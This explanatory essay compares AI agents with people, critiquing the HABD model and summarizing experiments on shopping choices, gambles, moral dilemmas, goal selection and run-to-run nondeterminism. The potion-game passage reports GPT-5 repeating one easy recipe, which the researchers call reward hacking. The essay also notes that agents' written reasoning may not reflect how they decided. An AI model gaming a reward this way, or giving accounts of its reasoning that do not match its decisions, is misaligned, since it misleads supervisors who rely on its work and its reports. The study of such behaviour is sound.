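# How AI agents and people differ in decisions, speed and consistency

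## What is being compared, and one model of the differences

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. It reads something, such as a web page or a folder of files, chooses an action, gets the result, and chooses again until it finishes or runs out of time. These agents write software, answer customers and buy things, often alongside people doing the same job. Anyone who supervises them needs some idea of how they will behave. Supervisors might expect an agent to behave like a person, because it writes like one, or like a machine that does the same thing in the same way every time. Researchers have published versions of both ideas, and there are now enough experiments to test them.

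### Buying a phone

*The Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares how a person and an AI agent buy a smartphone. The person starts because she is fed up with her old phone or wants a better camera. She draws on what she already knows, narrows the options, thinks them over and orders her favourite. If it disappoints her, she shops differently next time. The agent starts when someone gives it an instruction. It retrieves information about the latest phones, works out in writing what the user needs, filters the list and places the order through a programming interface.

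Shops have begun to let agents make real purchases. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that OpenAI has launched a wallet for agent purchases at retailers' checkouts, and that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. Those caps would rule out many phones. Buyers are warier than shops. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle the transaction.

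The part of the agent that does the choosing is a *language model*, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how much chance enters:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

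If there are only two possible tokens and one scores a point higher, sampling picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. In theory, that share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0.

A model alone has no memory from one call to the next and cannot click on anything. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the software that runs the loop. The harness carries out the actions the model writes down and controls which records of earlier steps go back into the model.

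Everything the model receives at one step is its *context*. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from an experiment in a mock web shop. The context in this example contains the task (add the best product from the open tabs to the cart), the titles of two tabs showing headphones, the code of the visible part of the page, a list of nine permitted actions, and the agent's own notes from the previous step. The notes list a price of $38.99, a 70% rating from two reviews and a warning that the buyer cannot return the product. The researchers had planted the warning to see whether it would change the agent's choice. If the notes had left out the price, the agent would have had to go back and look for it.

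A *session* is one continuous interaction that shares a context, and a new session starts without that context unless the harness has saved some of it. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, point out that a conversation does not permanently change the model unless it later becomes training data. Zhang, Yan and colleagues end the phone example with the user's feedback improving the agent through reinforcement learning (training by reward). A developer may do that between versions. Without such training or saved context, an agent that bought a bad phone on Monday starts Tuesday's session just as it started Monday's, whereas a person would remember the mistake.

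A *run* is one complete attempt at the task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) represents a run as a chain of steps. At step k, the model receives context C_k and generates a response G_k, and the environment returns a result R_k. The next context contains all three. The agent's *policy*, π(a | C), maps the context it receives to the probabilities of its possible actions. If a policy gives a 60% chance of buying one phone and a 40% chance of buying another, an agent that buys either phone has followed its policy.

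Two proposals for a behavioural science of agents build on this distinction between the model and the whole system. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and acts to achieve goals. It compares the model to the brain, which makes behaviour possible, but memory, tools, setting and past interactions also help to determine what the agent does. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) uses "behaviour" only for goal-directed action that unfolds over time, adapts to feedback and has consequences for people. An isolated answer to a question does not count unless it is part of a longer task, such as making a purchase. The paper also sorts the causes of behaviour into a foundational layer (architecture, memory, what the model has learned to represent) and a modulation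 layer (roles, objectives, rules, other parties). To find out which layer causes a habit, a researcher changes the instructions and the setting and checks whether the habit persists.

### The HABD model

Zhang, Yan and colleagues want to tell agents from people in records of online activity, and eventually to have agents supervise other agents. For that they need to know where agents and people differ, so they propose the Human-Agent Behavioral Disparity (HABD) model, which makes a claim about people and a claim about agents on each of five dimensions. The last column below, which is not part of their model, gives an observation that would count against each claim about agents.

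| Dimension | Claim about people | Claim about agents | What would contradict the claim about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision mechanism | Under limits of time, information and mental capacity, they settle for an option that is good enough | They follow formal rules or data-driven models along fully traceable, mathematically consistent paths | The same input leads to different choices, or an irrelevant change, such as the order of products, reverses the choice |
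| Execution efficiency | Response times vary a great deal with physical and mental state | Hardware and the complexity of the algorithm fix the response time, which is therefore predictable | The same agent takes widely different times over the same task on the same hardware |
| Intention-behaviour consistency | Slips of movement and inner conflict pull acts away from intentions | Acts strictly follow the policy, and logs hold the complete chain of decisions | An agent writes down a plan and then does something else |
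| Behavioural inertia | They save effort by repeating routines, sometimes at the cost of adapting | They refine behaviour through an explicit objective and keep a rigorously consistent pattern | An agent carries on with a routine after it has stopped serving the objective |
| Irrational patterns | They show systematic biases, such as anchoring on a number they saw first | Those trained by reinforcement learning only maximise expected value, free of emotion | An agent takes an option that is worse on every count, or lets an irrelevant cue sway it |

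The claim about human decisions comes from Herbert Simon, who in 1955 set out what economists now call *bounded rationality*. A perfectly rational buyer would compare every phone on sale on every feature and choose the best. In Simon's account, a buyer has limited time, information and ability to calculate. So she sets a standard, perhaps a decent camera for under $400, and takes a phone that meets it. Simon called this *satisficing*.

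HABD contrasts agents with this buyer as if agents had no such limits, but they do have some. In the experiments that Cherep and colleagues ran in an existing mock shop, each run ended after at most ten actions, and most agents decided quickly instead of scrolling for more information. It is less clear whether that counts as satisficing. Cherep and colleagues doubt that bounded rationality explains much about agents, because agents show biases like people's without sharing the mental constraints that the theory starts from. They suspect that these biases come from training data and reward signals instead.

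The human side of the table is mostly textbook psychology, somewhat condensed. For instance, HABD lists anchoring under prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, but anchoring comes from their separate work on how people estimate things. This matters little, and the real problems are in the claims about agents.

### Rule-based software and sampled text

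Together, those claims describe a formal, traceable and deterministic system. Zhang, Yan and colleagues write that agent reliability is "rooted in formal determinism", and they allow for deviation only through program errors, environmental noise and exploration within controlled limits.

Plenty of software fits this description. A script that buys the cheapest phone with more than four stars will make the same choice tomorrow if the listings stay the same, and a programmer can find the line of code responsible. The paper's definition of agent behaviour includes pre-set rules, algorithms and learning models, so some of what it covers is deterministic. But the paper names the model behind only one agent in its case studies. That model is GPT-4o, a language model, and language models normally choose each token with a random draw.

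Like HABD, Yang and Zhai describe AI as deterministic, calling its decisions "largely predictable and reproducible" for anyone with access to the model's parameters. This is partly right. For a given input, the network computes the same output scores, apart from rounding, and someone who also fixed the random draws could in principle replay a run step by step. In practice this is difficult. Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which should remove chance, but their agents' scores still varied from run to run. They attribute this partly to rounding and to the way servers process many requests together.

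An agent can be perfectly repeatable and still choose badly. When Cherep and colleagues gave agents pairs of products, one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, was about 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it had viewed that product first. Its choices were nearly deterministic, but they followed viewing order, which has nothing to do with which product is better.

Agents are also "traceable" only in a limited sense. A harness can log every context and action, giving auditors a useful record that human shoppers don't leave. The log shows what the agent received, wrote and did, but not why the network scored one phone above another. Cherep and colleagues warn that the reasoning their agents wrote down may not reflect how the models decided.

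The claim about intentions has a different flaw. HABD compares a person's acts with their intentions, but compares an agent's acts with its policy. Since the policy is whatever produces the acts, the acts always match it. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to compare an agent's acts with something separate from them, such as a plan the agent wrote beforehand.

### Two case studies

The evidence from Zhang, Yan and colleagues is two case studies in computer security, one on attack and one on defence. They report no repeated trials, measure of spread or number of human participants.

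In the attacking case, the agent used 2 million tokens without success. It succeeded only after the researchers added structured prompts, which totalled 500,000 tokens according to the paper. In the paper's discussion, however, the human engineers reach the goal "with only 500,000 tokens" of such prompting. This is presumably a slip, since people do not run on tokens, but the paper uses the figure to contrast efficient human shortcuts with an agent stuck in enumeration. On the first account, the episode instead shows one agent failing or succeeding depending on what the researchers told it. That fits a much larger experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues on scientific tasks, in which the information given to an agent affected its results more than the size of its model or the time it had.

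The supporting example was a small programming job, which the agent finished much faster than the people did. But the people also had a language model write their code, so the example compared an agent working alone with a person working with a model. That comparison is worth studying, but it is not what HABD is about.

These data can't "systematically validate" the model, although the paper concludes that they do. Checking whether agents behave consistently requires at least two runs of the same task, and neither case tests for inertia or for biases such as anchoring. HABD is better read as a list of hypotheses, and it is useful as one because most of its claims are specific enough to test.

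### What a fair comparison needs

People and agents should face the same task with the same information. The shopping study by Cherep and colleagues comes fairly close. In it, 30 people and agents running on 17 models chose between the same 50 pairs of products, with the same "best seller" labels and similar nudges. Each person made 50 choices. But the people used a screen built for choosing between two options, while the agents moved between browser tabs and read the pages' code, which could account for part of any difference between them.

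A fair comparison also needs many people and many runs. Forty people differ in taste, budget and experience, while forty runs of one agent share a model and a set of instructions and differ only through chance and changes in the environment. The runs are more like one person making the same decision forty times with no memory of the earlier ones. A study that compares the spread among people with that among runs of a single agent will therefore tend to find people more varied, even if agents in general vary as much as people do. It would need to include a variety of models, harnesses and instructions to match the variety of people.

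Repeated runs are still necessary. Across the more than 18,000 runs that Wiedmann and colleagues collected, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configuration, so a single run is weak evidence about the agent that produced it. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task wording, tool errors, delays in the environment and the scoring rules as sources of variation outside the model. Researchers have to hold these steady or average over them.

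Averages can hide differences between agents and people. Suppose half of a group of people buy a $200 phone and half buy a $600 phone, while an agent buys a $400 phone on every run. Average spending is the same, but no one in the group bought what the agent did. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a milder case of this in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*. They had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and then had agents repeat the tasks in the role of each person. The agents matched the people well on whether to buy at all, with an F1 score of 0.9 (1 would be perfect agreement). But only about 2% of the pairs of person and agent chose the same product, a difference that would be missed by looking only at the decision to buy. Choosing the same product is a hard test in a shop as large as Amazon, and the natural benchmark would be how often a person picks the same product twice.

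A result for one agent may also not hold for another. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the coding model Devstral-2 on the same 500 software problems in two harnesses, and it solved 63.5% of them in one and 34.9% in the other. Changing the model matters too. In a mock store set up for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time.

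Even a new version under the same name can behave differently. Between its preview and its official release, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring products in the bottom row of the page to favoring those in the top row. Allouah and colleagues also told agents to ignore position, but this made little difference. Zhang, Zhang and Sun propose that a habit that survives a change of instructions probably belongs to the foundational layer. That would explain why a new version of the model could reverse the position preference.

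Zhang, Zhang and Sun conclude that whether an agent can stand in for a person depends on the model, the task and the layer. Similarly, nobody can test the claim that "agents are more consistent than people" without knowing the model, version, harness, temperature and task. The models in these shopping experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and many now have successors, so the figures are better evidence of how much behaviour can change from one model to the next than of how the newest agents shop.

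## How people and agents choose

Suppose a person or an agent can choose, a hundred times in a row, between getting nothing and taking a gamble. The gamble pays 1 point with probability 0.9 and costs 10 points with probability 0.1. Its expected value (the average payoff over many plays) is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1

so anyone who only wants points, and knows the odds, should turn it down every time. HABD implies that people and agents will differ here, since Zhang and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning agents "exclusively maximize expected value". When two researchers ran this gamble with people and with language models, both took it most of the time, and the models took it more often than the people did.

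### Satisficing and prospect theory

Simon's satisficing buyer takes the first phone that meets her standard. If two phones on the list meet it, she takes whichever comes first, even though she doesn't care about order. Simon also expected her standard to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, which keeps her from searching forever for a phone that doesn't exist.

Prospect theory deals with risk. Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current position, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. In 1992 they put numbers on this. For the typical participant in their experiments, the value of an outcome x was about

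v(x) = x^0.88 for gains
v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The factor 2.25 measures *loss aversion*. The exponent makes each additional dollar count slightly less than the one before. With these values, a gain of about $25 offsets a loss of $10.

People also misjudge how much weight a probability deserves. Tversky and Kahneman described this with a second function,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

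where γ is about 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 10% chance of losing gets a weight of about 0.17, and a 90% chance of winning gets only about 0.71. Applied to the gamble above, this gives 0.71 × 1 − 0.17 × 17.1, or about −2.2. Someone who reads a description of the gamble should therefore refuse it firmly.

But prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles when they can read the odds. When people learn the odds by playing, they tend to make the opposite mistake and act as if rare events were rarer than they are. Psychologists call this the *description-experience gap*. HABD's one line on prospect theory leaves it out, though agents often learn about their surroundings by trying things.

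### How a language model chooses

A language model answers "A" or "B" by drawing a token at random, a step that doesn't calculate an expected value. The probability of each token reflects what the model learned in training, first from predicting enormous amounts of text and then, usually, from rewards for good answers.

A model can also write out some reasoning r before it answers. The probability of an action a in context C is then a sum over everything the model might write first:

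π(a | C) = Σ_r p(r | C) × p(a | C, r)

If the model's written reasoning includes the calculation at the top of this section, the result, −0.1, becomes part of the context, and the model is much more likely to refuse the gamble. It is more likely to accept if the reasoning focuses on a run of nine wins instead. Written reasoning lets the model work out the expected value, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so or act on the answer.

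HABD's claim does fit some reinforcement learning. A program that knows the odds can compute the value V of each state s from the values of the states s′ that might follow it,

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [reward + γ V(s′)]

A program could calculate the expected total reward of each action, discounting later rewards by a factor γ, and then take the best action. It would refuse a gamble every time if the expected reward was lower than that of refusing. Reinforcement learning instead makes a language model more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well in training. Even if it did this perfectly, it would maximise the average score from human graders or software tests in training, which is different from maximising points in a new game.

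A chooser who doesn't maximise expected value isn't necessarily biased. For example, a person who refuses to bet her savings on a slightly favourable coin flip is being sensible. Taking an option that is worse in every respect, or changing a choice because of something that shouldn't matter, is stronger evidence of bias.

### Learning from a hundred rounds

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave people and models four such choice tasks. Each participant played one task for 100 rounds without knowing the odds. After every round, they saw the payoff from their choice and the payoff they would have got from the other option. The study included 110 people, at least 25 per task, and two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model played each task 40 times in an ordinary chat and 40 times with a full list of past results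 in every prompt.

The table gives the percentage of rounds in which they chose option B.

| Task | Option A | Option B | People | GPT-4o mini, chat | GPT-4o mini, list | Gemini, chat | Gemini, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | 71 | 82 | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 (90%) or +10 (10%) | 28 | 49 | 33 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 or 0 | 8 whenever A pays 6, otherwise 0 | 91 | 59 | 77 | 67 | 96 |
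| 4 | 6 or 0 | 9 whenever A pays 0, otherwise 0 | 65 | 51 | 53 | 50 | 61 |

In task 1, the gamble above, people and models mostly chose the losing option. In task 2, they mostly avoided a gamble worth +0.1 per round. So both acted as if the rare outcome hardly counted.

A short memory is enough to produce this. In task 1, a person or agent who considers only the last five rounds will see no losses 59% of the time (0.9^5) and take the gamble. With a memory of one round, the figure is 90%, which is exactly how often GPT-4o mini took the gamble when it had the list of results. But task 1 is a fairly lenient test. Someone who remembered all 100 rounds would still see a positive average about 45% of the time through luck, and each wrong choice loses only a tenth of a point on average.

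In task 3, option B never pays less than A and pays more half the time, so no attitude to risk can justify choosing A once the pattern is clear. People chose A in 9% of rounds, while GPT-4o mini in a chat chose it in 41%, which is too often for the first few rounds of learning to explain. Part of the explanation may be win-stay, lose-shift, the rule of keeping to an option that has just paid and otherwise switching. Neither option pays in half the rounds of task 3, so anyone following this rule keeps abandoning the better option. The rule matched 88% of GPT-4o mini's choices in chats across the four tasks.

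The other combinations of model and prompt came closer to a simpler rule of choosing whatever would have paid best in the last round. That rule matched between 82% and 91% of their choices, against 67% of people's. The models could have averaged the full list of results they were shown, but only Gemini did anything like this, and mainly in task 3.

People were most likely to take the gamble in task 1 three rounds after a loss. Their caution then returned gradually over the following rounds, as if they thought another loss was becoming due. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this wave to people searching for patterns in a random sequence. It does not fit the idea that people have the same habit in a weaker form. Someone who remembered only the last three rounds would take the gamble about 73% of the time, close to the 71% for people, but would avoid it for three rounds after a loss.

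People also showed an effect called "surprise triggers change", meaning that they tended to switch options after a surprise, even if their last choice had just worked. In task 1, people who had just taken the gamble left it 33% of the time after a loss of 10 and 22% of the time after an ordinary win. A dislike of losses could explain that difference, but people who had just chosen the safe option also moved into the gamble more often after seeing it lose 10 (58%) than after seeing it win (48%). In task 2, people who had just taken the gamble left it 67% of the time after winning 10, compared with 48% after losing a point.

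Horowitz and Plonsky report that no model did this, although they don't print the analysis. The human figures also rest on little data. By a rough count, the 58% comes from between 70 and 100 rounds. But earlier experiments found the same effect in people, so it probably isn't a fluke.

A larger limitation is that the models had to answer with a single character, so they could not write out an average, the most obvious way for a language model to do well here. The experiment shows how these models chose without written reasoning. It is weak evidence of how an agent would choose if it could keep notes or run a calculation.

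### Choosing products

Shopping agents usually write out their thinking before they act. Agents in the mock shop that Cherep and colleagues used did this before each action, but their choices still followed a few cues very closely. For 14 of the 17 models, a higher customer rating raised the chance of choosing a product by between 34 and 81 percentage points. The effect on people was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

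Preferring a well-rated product is reasonable, but the way the agents combined ratings and price looks less like maximising. GPT-5 was about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper product of an ordinary pair, and 76 points more likely when the two products had equal ratings. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figure rose from 30 to 93 points. This suggests that the agents chose by rating and, if the ratings were equal, by price. The size of the price gap mattered little, and even doubling the price of one product had only a modest effect, whereas a buyer weighing costs against benefits should care more about saving fifty dollars than saving one.

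Instructions also changed the agents' choices abruptly. When told that the user was on a tight budget, the agents chose mainly on price and gave ratings much less weight. That may be what the user wants, but a person shopping for a friend on a tight budget would probably still pay two dollars more for sturdier headphones.

The order in which products are viewed is the best test of whether a plainly irrelevant cue affects choices. On this test, the comparison with people is weaker than the headline results suggest. Only four of the 17 models showed a statistically significant order effect on the pairs that people also judged. Strong effects became common only when the researchers gave both products the same rating, or the same rating and price. Most of the affected models then favoured the product they had viewed second. No people judged those matched pairs, and going by order is a fairly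 harmless way to choose between equally good products.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much an agent's position bias can cost the user, by raising the price of one of two identical products until the agent stops choosing it. All the models tested favoured the first product. For models that responded to price, the first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price of a pair of headphones. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, which hardly responded to price. When Allouah and colleagues told their agents to put price first, the agents responded more strongly to price, but position still affected their choices.

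Nudge labels such as "This product is a best seller!" also made people more likely to choose a product, by about 10 points. This was the only one of the four effects in people that reached significance. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4 was 37 points. Some nudges, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", contain useful information, so responding to them isn't necessarily a mistake.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are between three and more than ten times as susceptible as people. These multiples are unreliable because most of the human effects they divide by may be zero. Averaging can also hide how strongly individuals respond. If ten of the 30 people always bought the cheaper product, ten always bought the more expensive one and ten chose by colour, the average effect of price would be zero, even though most of them followed price exactly. Runs of one model share a rule, so their choices don't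 cancel out. The experiment therefore shows that a given agent is easier to steer than a crowd of people, but not that it is easier to steer than each person in the crowd.

### Moral choices

Rewording a moral dilemma is another kind of irrelevant change. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people on moral dilemmas. The first study in its preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when a dilemma set self-interest against the common good. When a dilemma set the best overall result against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger *omission bias*, meaning they usually endorsed doing nothing over acting.

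People have this bias too, so the models differ from them in degree. In the second study, with 490 people, the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, a tendency people did not show. If a model says "no" when asked whether a doctor should continue a treatment, and "no" again when asked whether she should stop it, it has given opposite advice about the same patient. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases persisted in the models when the researchers moved to more everyday dilemmas.

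The agents were inconsistent, even if they are free from emotional interference, as HABD says. They also didn't follow the utilitarian rule of acting whenever that would save more people.

The leaning towards "no" can also distort studies of moral choice. If "yes" always means acting, a model that tends to answer "no" will appear to have a principled objection to acting. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about their moral judgements do not hold up. Cheung and colleagues were right to vary the wording, but this can't rule out every such artefact. The omission bias therefore deserves a little less confidence than the inconsistency, which is itself an effect of wording.

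### Choosing a goal

In all these experiments, someone else had decided what the choice was about. Agents increasingly get vague instructions and have to decide what to work on. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game about brewing potions.

In the game, players try to make six potions, each of which requires two or four ingredients in a particular order that they have to discover. On each of 144 trials, the player picks a potion and its ingredients, then learns whether the attempt worked. Some recipes contain others, so learning one can help with another. The game ends with a surprise test on all six potions, and players aren't paid for learning. The 175 people had played the game on a screen for an earlier study. Five models played it in text, 50 runs each. One of them was Centaur,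 which its developers had trained further on psychology experiments to imitate people.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the same potion as on the last trial | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Picked a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Got the recipe right during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
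| Got the recipe right in the final test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |

People typically worked through the potions, learned several recipes and then rehearsed them in rotation. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and made it repeatedly. The model's median score in the final test was 17%, the score a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six.

Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward is for. The term seems a bit too harsh for GPT-5's behaviour. The game gives positive feedback for a correct potion and doesn't require variety, so repeating a known recipe is a good way to maximise success. This is arguably the closest any model in this section comes to HABD's maximiser, though it would not satisfy a supervisor who wanted the model to learn the whole game.

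Claude Sonnet 4.5 stuck to one potion almost as consistently as GPT-5 did, but it hardly ever got the recipe right. In each of its 50 runs, it most often chose the first potion on the list. People showed no such preference, and Qwen3 32B tended to choose options further down.

Claude picked two-ingredient potions 62% of the time, almost the same as people, at 61%. People chose a mix of easy and hard potions, while Claude's individual runs seem to have gone almost entirely one way or the other, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points against 14 for people. The list order varied between versions of the game, and Claude most likely took whatever came first, which was an easy potion in some versions and a hard one in others.

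Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did, sometimes cycled through the set as they did, and got nearly everything right in the test. But it was too uniformly good to pass for a sample of people, since its test scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, compared with 32 for people. It also rarely tried ingredients in their displayed order, which many people did to keep track of what they had ruled out.

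Across runs, all five models varied less than people did in the final test, and much less in how systematically they searched. But GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B varied more than people in their success during free choice, because some of their runs never found a recipe that worked.

Asking models to reason step by step had a small overall effect on goal choice, according to Molinaro and colleagues. That description fits GPT-5, which still repeated potions 98% of the time. Its success during free choice rose to 99%, but because of this repetition its test score rose only to 32%. The description fits less well for Qwen3 32B, whose repetition rate fell from 94% to 69%, and for Gemini, whose rate fell from 53% to 30%, making it less like people. Telling the models to act as the university students in the original study had almost no effect on GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B, but it made Gemini rotate through potions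 far more than the real students had.

Changing the story had a bigger effect on Claude, whose success during free choice rose from 7% to 45% when the potions became acrobatic moves with the same underlying structure. With invented words it was 17%. A chooser that maximised expected value would do equally well in all three versions. Most models still differed from people in these versions, and in a separate experiment on sticking with a goal.

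In *The Behavior Gap*, Baidya, Das and Gao (2025) gave agents partial transcripts of real customer-support conversations and compared each agent's next move with the human expert's. The GPT-4o agent's tool use overlapped very little with the experts', with an F1 score of 0.14 out of 1. The agents called tools too often, and frequently the wrong ones. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because a GPT-4o classifier had to infer from the transcripts which tools the experts had used. Two good experts might well make different moves, too. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that agents simulating users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, while people tended to work towards one step by step.

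### Compromising with a partner

Choices at work often depend on a colleague, too. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 764 people with 800 agents in a game for pairs. Players look for food at one of nine locations. They have to learn from experience that locations further out offer more food but a greater risk of attack by a predator. After 120 rounds alone, each player gets a partner for 60 more. Each partner chooses a location, the pair goes to the midpoint, and they share the result equally.

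All the agents ran on one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Without personas, their attitudes to risk varied only about half as much as people's, so the researchers gave them personas that made them cautious, neutral or bold. Because the researchers created this variety, only the agents' behaviour with a partner can be compared with people's.

On average, agents compromised much as people did, with the more cautious and the bolder member of a pair each moving towards the other's choice. The one visible difference was that the bolder partner moved further among people (about 0.54 steps against 0.34), while the more cautious partner moved further among agents (0.67 against 0.36).

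People and agents differ more in how they adjust from one round to the next. A person who was three steps further out than their partner moved back by about 1.1 steps on the next round, compared with about 0.2 steps for an agent in the same position. People also tended to move towards a partner who had just moved towards them, while agents showed no detectable response of this kind.

To measure how much players cared about where their partner wanted to go, Okada and colleagues fitted a model in which the appeal of location x is

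L(x) = w × O(x) + (1 − w) × Q(x)

Here Q(x) is how good the location looks to the player alone, and O(x) is highest where the player expects the partner to choose. A player with a weight w of 0 ignores the partner, and one with a weight of 1 follows them completely. A player with a negative weight avoids where they expect the partner to choose, and the formula changes slightly in this case. The average weight was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and 42% of agents had a weight of zero or less.

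The players also divided up responsibility after each round. Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for attacks, although agents did so less and split responsibility evenly 74% of the time. People who gave more weight to their partner also claimed credit less selfishly. Among agents, this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners were, so how fairly an agent divided responsibility gave little indication of how accommodating it had been.

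Agents and people can reach a similar average by different processes, as they did with the gamble and the share of easy potions. The average is a reasonable guide to behavior while conditions stay the same, but a poor one when something changes. If a partner suddenly makes a concession, a person will tend to return it and one of these agents probably won't. If a gamble that usually loses a point suddenly gains 10, many people will switch away from it, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash would mostly choose it again.

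It is less certain that current agents would do the same, because most of these results come from models that now have successors. The gambling results are the most dated, since they come from two small models that could not write out any reasoning. The results on compromise come from a single Meta model that Llama 4 had already succeeded. The work on moral dilemmas used models from 2025 or earlier. The potion game results are the most likely to hold for newer agents, because Molinaro and colleagues repeated the game with GPT-5.4, which played the original version on a screen, and report that their conclusions did not change.

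## Whether the same agent does the same thing twice

A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking and refund the fare, and the agent agrees. Its supervisor may want to know whether the agent would agree again if it got the same request tomorrow, or if the customer had worded the request differently. She may also want to know whether it applies the refund rules the same way after two hundred other requests, and whether a thousand copies of it would differ from one another as much as a thousand clerks do. Zhang and colleagues don't separate these cases when they claim that agents follow "mathematically consistent decision paths", and the claim is much more accurate for some than for others.

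### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of variation between runs is that each token is sampled at random. If the most likely token has a 99% chance at each of 100 positions, the chance of picking it every time is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Most of the resulting differences are harmless synonyms, but some change a decision.

Outputs still vary at temperature 0, as Bjarnason and colleagues found with their coding agents. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to the way computers add numbers. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the sum:

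(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0
0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the top line, 0.1 is too small to register next to 10^20 and disappears.

The order of addition varies because a server handles requests from many customers together in a batch, and the fastest order depends on the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines found that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, which engineers had often blamed, plays no part when a model is only producing text.

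The rounding differences are tiny and change a token only when two candidates nearly tie, which eventually happens in a long answer. Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

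When the researchers kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This slowed the server. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

So an operator who controls the servers can get the repeatability that HABD describes, as long as the input stays the same. Customers who rent a model usually can't, and they often can't even set the temperature for reasoning models (those trained to write out long reasoning before answering).

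Two runs of the same agent rarely have the same input for long, because the input includes the results of the agent's own actions. A search engine can reorder its results, a page can change or a request can time out. Small differences also compound. If one run searches for "refund policy" and another for "cancellation policy", they may open different pages, and from then on even a deterministic model receives different input in each run.

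### Repeating the same task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by testing 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, and another language model plays the customer. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers repeated each task and set the temperature to 0 wherever they could.

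Their measure of *outcome consistency* for one task is

C = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half succeed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36.

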